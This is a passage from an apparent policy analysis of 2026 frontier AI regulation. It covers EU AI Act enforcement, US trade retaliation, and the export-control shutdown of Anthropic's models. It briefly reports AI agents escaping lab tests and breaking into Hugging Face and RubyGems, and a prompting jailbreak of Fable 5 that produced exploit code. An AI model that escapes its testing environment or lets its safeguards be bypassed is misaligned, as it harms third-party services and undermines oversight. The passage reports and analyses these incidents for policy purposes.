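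Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Both companies had volunteered information, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article. The Commission wanted to know more about the break-ins and whether they had affected EU-based organisations.

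Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January (relayed in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had so far only asked for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had therefore not yet decided whether to open a case about five months after OpenAI's disclosure.

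#### The case that testing is exempt

The companies' best defence is Article 2(8) of the Act, which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). According to Recital 25, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, this exclusion covers work on a future product as well as pure science (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

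Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act very clearly does not apply to testing. He thinks its drafters never imagined agents escaping from a laboratory, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say a developer had put an agent into service because it escaped. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no consensus among lawyers, but described the Act to Soares as product legislation. Its central concepts are placing a product on the market and putting it into service, which developers normally do on purpose.

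#### The case that the Commission can act

An unnamed Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. OpenAI's agent had broken into Hugging Face, a worldwide platform for sharing AI models, and the break-in affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

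The Commission also told Soares, more broadly, that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks across a model's whole life, from the start of its main training run until its retirement. Pistillo finds support for this in Article 55 of the Act and in the code of practice, whose signatories agree to assess risks during development, before a model reaches the market. The duty to notify the Commission about a large model can also arise before release. These duties would be odd if the Act covered nothing that happened before release.

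The Commission appears to have applied this view already. Soares reports that in May, OpenAI's models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers, and that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had failed to submit a report on the incident, as the Act required. A duty to report that incident makes sense only if the Act can cover at least some accidents during testing.

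#### Which reading is stronger

The text favours Scannell's position for a model that no one in the EU has ever been able to use. Under Recital 97 (reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*), a developer's duties begin when it places a model on the market. The Commission can point to another sentence in the recital, under which systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", but that sentence doesn't specify which obligations are relevant before release.

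Article 2(8) also has an exception for testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial outside a laboratory to gather reliable data. The agents' accidental break-in doesn't fit that definition well, even though they reached real companies, so the exception may not help the Commission.

The Commission's case is much stronger if the developer later sells the same model in the EU. Under Recital 97, the developer must still comply once a model reaches the market after a period of research. The Commission could then ask whether the developer had properly assessed the model's risks during development, and treat the escape as evidence that it had not. Bloomberg's sources similarly said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

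Even if the Commission won, it would have only limited control over testing. It could fine a developer after an escape, and that prospect might make companies more careful. But it could not require permission before a dangerous test, and withdrawing a model from the EU market would not stop the developer from testing it in California. An approval rule that applied at release would also come too late, because the agents did their damage before anyone had to decide whether to release them.

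The AI Office may also lack the staff for a long dispute. Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that about 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety in June 2026. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the office had the legal powers it needed but should get more money, expertise and political support. A Commission spokesperson said in September that the EU already had "everything in place".

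### Models that developers keep for themselves

A developer can use a model for months without offering it to anyone else. Pistillo notes that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. A company might also never release its best model, and use it only to write code, run experiments and design the next one. Some of the most serious concerns about frontier AI involve this kind of internal use, because each generation of models could speed up the development of the next while few outsiders knew.

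Recital 97 excludes models that a company uses for "purely internal processes", provided that those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission interprets this exclusion narrowly in its FAQ, where it counts internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to such a product or service or affects the rights of people in the EU.

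Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on Google's Gemini models, shows how hard it can be to draw this line. Google says AlphaEvolve has improved its data centres, chip design and AI training. Google sells services that run on those data centres, so the Commission could argue that AlphaEvolve contributes to products that Europeans buy. Google could answer that AlphaEvolve is not essential to those services, because they would work without it, only less efficiently.

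Pistillo sets out several ways to bring more internal use within the Act. One relies on the definition of putting an AI system into service, which includes supplying it for the company's "own use in the Union". An American developer would arguably put an internal coding agent into service by giving it to its engineers in Paris. Another relies on a rule that covers systems outside the EU if people inside it use their output. On this argument, the Act might apply if a company's European staff worked with research results from an agent in California.

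One objection is that these provisions concern AI systems, meaning complete tools, whereas the systemic-risk duties concern the general-purpose models inside them. For models, the Act mentions only placing on the market. In reply, Pistillo cites Recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. He adds that the exemption for scientific research is narrow because it covers only systems that a company develops and uses solely for that purpose, so a model that also helped the legal department would not qualify.

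This argument is careful but depends heavily on a recital. The Court of Justice has held that a recital can help interpret a legal rule but can't be one. Pistillo himself calls the matter an open question, and the Commission acknowledges in its FAQ that only the Court can give an authoritative answer.

The argument also requires some link to the EU. A developer could break that link by restricting its most capable internal model to staff in San Francisco and keeping the model's direct output away from its European offices. That would cost far less than leaving the European market, because the company could still sell its other models there. California's SB 53 explicitly covers internal use, wherever a developer's customers are.

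### Models for selected organisations

Trusted-access programmes fall between internal use and public release. GovAI's examples from 2026 are Claude Mythos, GPT-5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind. Whether the Act covers such a model depends on who gets it. The Commission considers a model placed on the EU market when it is first made available there by any route, including an API, and EU product law has no exception for small numbers of customers. Supplying a model commercially to one bank in Frankfurt would therefore probably count as placing it on the market. If every organisation in the programme were American, the developer would not have placed the model on the EU market.

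The Commission has the clearest right to inspect a restricted model when European organisations already have access to it. If the developer excludes Europeans entirely, the Commission loses its best legal ground for demanding an inspection, even though criminals could use a stolen copy against European hospitals or power grids.

In the spring of 2026, European officials had to rely on Anthropic's cooperation. Pisonero Hernández reported in June that Anthropic had offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. ENISA advises the Commission but has no power to approve AI models. Virkkunen said that complying with requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models would become mandatory in August. That requirement applies to models the Act covers, so it would not help with a model that its developer had kept entirely out of the EU.

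Britain has left the EU. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has no legal right to inspect them and depends on agreements with developers. In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. Early access gives officials time to examine a model before the public can use it, which the EU's code does not guarantee. But the developers could have released both models whatever the institute found, and they can decline to share future ones.

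The American export controls of June 2026 cut off even the organisations in Mythos's trusted-access programme. A European authority could therefore need the US government's permission to examine the model, even if it had the developer's consent or had made a valid demand under Article 92.

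## American government pressure on other countries' AI rules

A developer that objects to a foreign rule can only threaten to withdraw its own products, but its host government can also put tariffs on cars and wine, refuse visas to officials or stop sharing intelligence. An importing state may face these penalties even if the developer is willing to comply.

Retaliation adds a term, *R*, to the bargaining model. *R* is the expected damage, meaning the probability of retaliation multiplied by the damage it would do. If the developer obeys a rule, the value of the harm prevented, *G*, must now exceed the lost use plus *R*.

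*R* can be large even if retaliation is unlikely. The EU sold about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, so an extra tariff of five percentage points would come to about €26 billion a year if trade held steady. If European exporters absorbed a fifth of that by cutting their prices, and the chance of such a tariff were one in four, the expected cost would be about €1.3 billion a year. That is slightly more than the $1.2 billion that users and firms lost in the earlier example where the developer obeyed the rule, so the threat would roughly double the rule's cost.

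American retaliation also hurts the United States. American importers pay the tariff first, and since 2023 EU law has allowed the bloc to respond to this kind of coercion with its own restrictions, including on services.

### Tariffs and trade investigations

President Trump set out the policy a month into his second term in The White House's *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (2025), a memorandum dated 21 February. He promised tariffs against governments that imposed "discriminatory" or "disproportionate" fines, taxes or other burdens on American companies. He did not mention AI, but he told officials to consider foreign regulations that could inhibit American companies' growth and any practices that could make them jeopardise their intellectual property. A trade lawyer could argue that both descriptions fit a compulsory safety case, because it delays a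 product and discloses confidential test results to foreign officials. That August, Trump threatened to restrict exports of American chips to countries with digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory.

The threats have worked best against taxes. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. In 2026 he threatened a 100% tariff on goods from EU countries planning similar taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.

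Carrying out a tariff threat now takes longer. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of Trump's tariffs did not authorise them. According to the law firm Thompson Hine (2026), the administration turned instead to Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. Before imposing tariffs under that section, the US Trade Representative must investigate whether a foreign practice is unreasonable or discriminatory and burdens American commerce.

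American officials have complained about the AI Act as well, though less forcefully. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) publishes a yearly list of foreign trade barriers, and NetChoice (2025), an industry group, welcomed the Act's inclusion in the 2025 list. The campaigner St. Louis (2026) reports in *Trump’s Updated “Special Book”* that the 2026 list also includes the Act, along with AI policies from five other jurisdictions. Most of the new complaints concerned support for local AI industries, such as Japan's subsidies. The Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* describes another of these complaints, about South Korea's exclusion of American firms from bids to supply AI chips and cloud services.

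Industry supplies much of the material for these lists. The trade association CCIA (2026) reported 516 existing or proposed digital barriers in 61 countries. ICLE, an American research centre, expected several EU laws, including the AI Act, to cost major American technology firms more than $100 million a year each. Being listed carries no penalty, but it shows a government what American negotiators may raise next. South Korea responded to the 2026 list by promising to keep consulting Washington (Lee, 2026, *South Korea signals continued engagement after US flags data, platform concerns*).

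In spring 2025, the US mission to the EU made the most direct American attempt to change Europe's rules for frontier models. It wrote to the Commission and several European governments to object to the draft code of practice. The Commission published the code that July, about two months late. The code's safety chapter still required the model reports that developers now send to the AI Office.

### Clauses in trade agreements

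An existing trade agreement can restrict a future approval rule. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020 bars them from requiring access to a foreign company's source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of selling the software. Regulators may still ask for the code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination". Canada could argue that reviewing one model is a specific examination, and the United States could reply that a rule covering every new model is not specific. A safety case that relied on test results and supervised access to the model would mostly avoid the problem.

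Malaysia accepted a broader restriction in October 2025, signing an agreement not to make American companies hand over technology, source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business there. St. Louis argues that countries should not feel bound to weaken their protections because of deals they signed under tariffs that the Supreme Court has since ruled illegal.

The EU and the United States disagree about what they promised each other. Their July 2025 trade deal capped American tariffs on most EU goods at 15%, and in a joint statement that August they agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The Commission says it kept its right to regulate. In December 2025, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the deal contained "language about no discrimination against US digital actors", according to Bloomberg's *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech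 After Trade Deal* (2025). Reuters' *USTR welcomes EU progress on trade deal* (2026) reported that in May 2026 his office was still asking the EU to deal with regulatory matters covered by the agreement.

An approval rule that applied equally to every frontier developer could still fall mostly on American companies, because they make most of the leading models. In *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, Nagrath (2026) similarly argues that the existing Act burdens American firms disproportionately and could weaken them against Chinese competitors.

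### Visa restrictions

On 28 May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreigners who, in his view, censor Americans. He accused some foreign officials of acting against American technology companies without authority (Rubio 2025, *Announcement of a Visa Restriction Policy Targeting Foreign Nationals Who Censor Americans*). That August, the administration publicly considered sanctions on EU officials who enforced the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on illegal content online, according to TechRepublic's *US Imposes Visa Bans on Five Europeans Over Alleged Pressure*.

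On 23 December, the State Department barred five people from entering the United States: Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who had rejected Altman's objections to the AI Act, and four campaigners against disinformation and online hate (Bahgat, 2025, *US bans ex-EU commissioner, others over social media rules*). The American complaint was about social media, not AI. Fortune (2025) reported that President Emmanuel Macron of France called the bans "intimidation and coercion".

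The policy can affect people outside government. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which has criticised it in connection with a lawsuit, says it targets researchers, fact-checkers and people who work on safety at online platforms. If the State Department extended it to AI, an expert who reviewed safety cases in Brussels might be unable to visit a laboratory in San Francisco or work there later. Few people can do this work, so even a small number of bans could slow the reviews.

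### Apple's encrypted backup in Britain

In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide a way to access customers' encrypted data in iCloud, its online storage service. The order reportedly covered customers anywhere in the world. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act allows such orders and forbids companies from disclosing them, but the Washington Post revealed this one in February. The order threatened Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts backups, photos and notes so that even Apple cannot read them.

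Apple refused to build the access. On 21 February it stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain and said that existing users would eventually have to turn it off. The dispute continued because the order also applied outside Britain. Apple also challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance.

US Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Andy Biggs urged Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, to reconsider cooperating with Britain on cybersecurity and intelligence if it did not back down. Gabbard asked government lawyers whether the order broke an agreement that lets British investigators request data directly from American companies. Trump said he had told Prime Minister Keir Starmer that he could not make this demand, and compared it to something China would do.

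On 18 August Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' encrypted data. But in September the Home Office reportedly issued a new order limited to British users. Apple still did not offer the setting to new users in Britain that autumn.

American pressure very probably contributed to the change. In July, British officials had told reporters that the dispute threatened technology agreements with the United States and that the Home Office would have to back down. Apple's legal challenge gave ministers another reason to retreat, so American pressure may not have been decisive by itself.

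Britain dropped the worldwide part of its demand but kept the domestic part. An approval rule for models offered to British users would resemble the second order. The American government could not object that such a rule exposed Americans' private data, but it could still call the rule a trade barrier.

### Britain's frontier AI bill

In July 2024 Britain's new Labour government promised legislation for developers of the most powerful AI models, and ministers planned to publish a bill by the end of that year. In February 2025 Labour sources told the Guardian that the government had delayed the bill, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. By June ministers were planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which meant waiting at least another year.

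The sources were anonymous, and no American official had publicly threatened Britain over the bill. Ministers also wanted AI companies to invest in Britain, and a fight over copyright in Parliament gave them a practical reason to start again on the bill. The government may well have anticipated American objections, but that is harder to prove than a response to an open threat.

Britain still faced American pressure on other subjects after it dropped an AI bill. In December 2025 the United States suspended a technology partnership that the two countries had signed three months earlier. American officials were reportedly frustrated over issues including food standards and Britain's digital services tax.

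### The EU's AI timetable

There is more public evidence about the EU, but it is mixed. On 11 February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. The same day, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen denied that American pressure had prompted its lighter approach, and said the aim was to make Europe more competitive.

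The larger change concerned "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The AI Act's duties for these systems were due to begin in August 2026. In July 2025 the Commission rejected calls for a delay, and a spokesman said there would be "no stop the clock". But on 19 November it proposed a delay, and in 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone most of these duties until December 2027.

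Between the refusal and the proposal, Trump threatened tariffs over digital rules. An unnamed senior EU official told the Financial Times in November that the Commission had been discussing adjustments to the AI Act with his administration. This is the best evidence that American pressure mattered, but it does not show that the talks changed the Commission's mind.

European causes explain the delay at least as well as American pressure does. In September 2024, before Trump's re-election, Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a report for the Commission that heavy regulation was holding back European technology companies. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were also late. Without them, a maker of medical software would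 have had to meet the law's general requirements with little agreed guidance.

The EU's choice of which rules to delay also suggests that American pressure was not the main cause. The EU postponed duties that affect many European manufacturers, hospitals and banks, but kept the August 2026 date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. Those are the rules that matter most to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. American pressure probably made it easier to agree on a delay, but the Commission would have had good reasons to propose one without it.

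### Fines despite the threats

The Commission has repeatedly fined American companies while Trump was threatening to retaliate.

| Date | Fine | American response |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Google, €2.95 billion | Trump threatened a Section 301 investigation |
| December 2025 | X, €120 million | USTR threatened European service companies, and the State Department barred five Europeans |
| July 2026 | Google, €890 million | Trump announced a trade investigation and predicted a "substantial" tariff |

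The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, favoured postponing the 2025 Google fine, according to *Google fine ‘creates uncertainty’ for EU-US trade deal, US Trade Representative says* (2026). The Commission imposed it anyway. Its competition chief, Teresa Ribera, promised to apply the rules "without fear or favour", according to the Financial Times' *Donald Trump threatens retaliatory tariffs after EU hits Google with €2.95bn fine*.

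That December USTR named European companies that it said had long enjoyed free access to the American market, and warned that it could impose fees or restrictions on foreign services. The list in Transport Topics includes Mistral, Europe's leading developer, which could lose its American customers if the EU imposes a rule on American developers.

The July 2026 dispute came while the two sides were already talking. Greer had said in April that American officials were discussing the Digital Markets Act with the Commission "really for the first time ever", according to ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026). After the second Google fine, he said in USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026) that real dialogue required a "ceasefire", and he described two other EU actions against Google as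 "de facto forced technology transfer". He could make the same complaint about a rule that made developers show officials how their models work.

Trump announced the trade investigation into the EU on 24 July. *US launches trade probe into EU over big tech fines* (Corlin and Ruffino, 2026) reported that the Commission welcomed talks but insisted on its regulatory "autonomy". *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that American lawmakers had asked for an investigation of the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. The AI Act was not the lawmakers' main target.

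In November, USTR proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods, but the official reason was excess industrial capacity (冯, 2026, *特朗普政府再挥舞301关税大棒*). The rate matches the ceiling in the 2025 trade deal, so a further tariff over digital rules would exceed it. Bernd Lange, who chairs the European Parliament's trade committee, thought Trump was using tariffs to press for more concessions.

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect nine days after Trump announced his investigation. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commission sent its first information requests on 1 September. These requests are a mild test of its resolve, since they burden a developer far less than a fine or an order to withdraw a model would.

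American pressure may also strengthen European support for independence from American technology. When the export controls of June 2026 cut Europeans off from two Anthropic models, the Commission warned against measures that discriminated against partners. Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) reported that Virkkunen said the episode showed "the need for Europe's technological sovereignty". If the United States can withdraw a model regardless of Europe's rules, Europeans have less reason to give up a safety rule to keep their access.

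## How the United States made release conditional in 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic and OpenAI while telling other governments not to burden American AI companies. The Commerce Department used export law against two new Anthropic models, and White House officials persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model. Congress had passed no law requiring approval of frontier models, but both companies waited for officials to agree, Anthropic before restoring access to its models and OpenAI before offering its new model to the public.

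### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump's 2 June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. A developer could ask whether a model it was building counted as a "covered frontier model". If it did, the developer could give officials access for up to 30 days before a limited release to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together.

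The director of the National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence service, would decide which models to cover, using classified tests of their cyber skills. A model that was poor at hacking but good at helping people make biological weapons would fall outside the framework. The order also sets no standard for a covered model to meet and no procedure for officials to follow if they think one is too dangerous to release.

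Section 3(c) states that nothing in that part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Some officials had earlier discussed something closer to that, publicly comparing the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI" (the FDA approves American medicines), according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*. A draft in May already ruled out licensing but allowed reviews of up to 90 days. According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, the president dropped the longer period after industry leaders argued that it would slow American developers relative to Chinese ones.

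The disclaimer limited only what officials could read into one part of the order. Section 5 preserved the powers that departments already had under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 was available to the public. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's trusted-access programme for cyber defence.

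On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, quotes the letter's main demand: Anthropic would need an "individually-validated license" to export or transfer either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties.

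The letter left Americans free to use both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that night. Its older models stayed available. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose, presumably because American customers then had a reason to complain too. It may have, but the legal risk is enough to explain the first night's shutdown, since the order took effect at once and a mistake could have led to prosecution.

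Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and talks continued daily. On 26 June Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos 5. He wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", the risks of the model reaching the wrong people, and that he considered the safeguards appropriate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Organisations on an approved list could use the model again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick also noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". He kept the right to change the licence requirements again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

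The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, about two and a half weeks after the shutdown. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, could have Mythos 5.

### What the government and Anthropic thought the danger was

Lutnick gave no reasons in his first letter. The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards through prompting. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, so it had little to gain from exaggerating.

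David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave the fullest version of the government's case, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. Sacks said that the jailbreak, a way of bypassing the model's safeguards, enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used the export control as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

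Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls. In July he told a congressional committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said such assessments were the job of another Commerce body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

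Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow. The company said that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous skills. Anthropic conceded that somebody would probably find one eventually, but argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no frontier developer could release anything.

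Anthropic then tried to reproduce Amazon's findings on weaker models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that every model tested could write the exploit, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but anyone with Amazon's report could check it.

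Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's testers rated the safeguards more highly than Kessler's testimony implies. Both views could be right, because very strong safeguards may still be too weak for a model that finds vulnerabilities better than almost any human expert.

The fix suggests that this jailbreak was minor. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and reports that it blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic's system sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which by Anthropic's own account can find the same vulnerabilities. The classifier therefore can't have done much to keep attackers from learning about them, though it may have reassured officials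 that Anthropic could close a gap quickly.

Some people suspected that the order came from a grudge against Anthropic. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy for Trump, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing Mythos as too dangerous to release broadly. The administration also restricted OpenAI two weeks later, which is some evidence against a grudge, although that restriction was a request rather than an order.

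### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. It was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick discussed the model with OpenAI's Sam Altman and wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

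OpenAI opened the preview the next day. It wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had told the government which partners were taking part, which sounds a little weaker than government approval of each one. It added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and from people defending computer systems. OpenAI accepted the limits because it thought they offered the best route to a broad release within weeks. In terms of the bargaining model, it chose a short review with a low chance of refusal over launching at once and risking a letter like Anthropic's.

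The administration gave OpenAI a "green light" on 7 July, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), and OpenAI released the model to the public two days later, after a 13-day limited preview. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reports that Altman said the product changed during the talks, which he described as a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

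In a CNBC report republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), two people said that the government would now decide which organisations could use new frontier models first. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the White House did not give approval for AI releases. However, Lutnick had written on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

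### The unpublished August framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their deadline of 1 August. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The one provision that has become public rules out any reading of the framework that would restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Axios' source said the framework depended on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

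In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) found in September that mainly large companies had read the framework, while open-source developers were largely left out. A large developer can therefore prepare for a review during training, but a smaller one may have to guess what officials will ask.

Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, sued for the documents under freedom-of-information law. The government handed over 132 pages in September, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found very little in them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House's cyber office declined in early November to produce the key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

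Some secrecy is reasonable, since published cyber tests could help a developer train its model to pass them. But officials could publish the threshold for review without publishing the tests, as Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* proposes. Countries that import the models also have a reason to want the framework's text. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's AI Security Institute could lose the early access it had to Fable 5, even if Anthropic wanted to continue it.

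The independence of the government's testers is also in doubt. CAISI, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is an independent division of the Commerce Department, but PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) found in November that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

### How an export licence can apply inside the United States

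The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally does this through published rules. It can act faster by sending one company a private notice, called an is-informed letter, which imposes the licence requirement at once.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The department had never used one to cut off every foreigner. Kessler told Congress that no other department reviewed the letter to Anthropic and that the law did not require such a review. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review applications for export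 licences, so imposing the control may have involved fewer departments than granting an exception to it would have.

The rules also treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. This is called a deemed export. For example, if a company shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer in San Francisco, the law treats it as an export to India. American citizens and permanent residents are exempt, but the letter could apply to Anthropic employees who are neither.

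Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The 2018 Act lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence if an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking skills give this second ground some factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for applying it to foreigners from every country.

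### Whether using a hosted model is an export

A Fable 5 user sends text to a server and gets text back. The model's weights, its trained parameters, stay on the server. Whether Anthropic exports anything in this exchange is unsettled, and the government's power over ordinary customers depends on the answer.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, finds the government's authority at least plausible on its face. He thinks export law best fits the model's weights, because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive the weights, so controlling them would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign staff. Some of the model's answers might also count as technology, because the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which could include instructions for a cyberattack. He finds a ban on all foreign access harder to defend. The department would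 have to argue that the ban was a necessary precaution because Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, is more sceptical. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release if it reveals nothing. Fable 5's users never see its weights, design or source code. The essay also rejects the theory that the model's answers are the export, because Lutnick's letter named the models, not any particular outputs.

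The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by asking it a vast number of questions and training another model on the answers, a method called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with reconstructing a program's source code from object code, the version a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do that, but the rules don't treat showing object code to a foreigner as a deemed export. The comparison is sensible but may understate the government's case, since Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese developers are already extracting its models' abilities this way.

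Past practice also supports the sceptics. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised companies that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no code or technology, and Mayer Brown notes that these opinions are still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. Congress would have little need for such a law if the department already had this power, though legislators sometimes pass laws to remove doubt.

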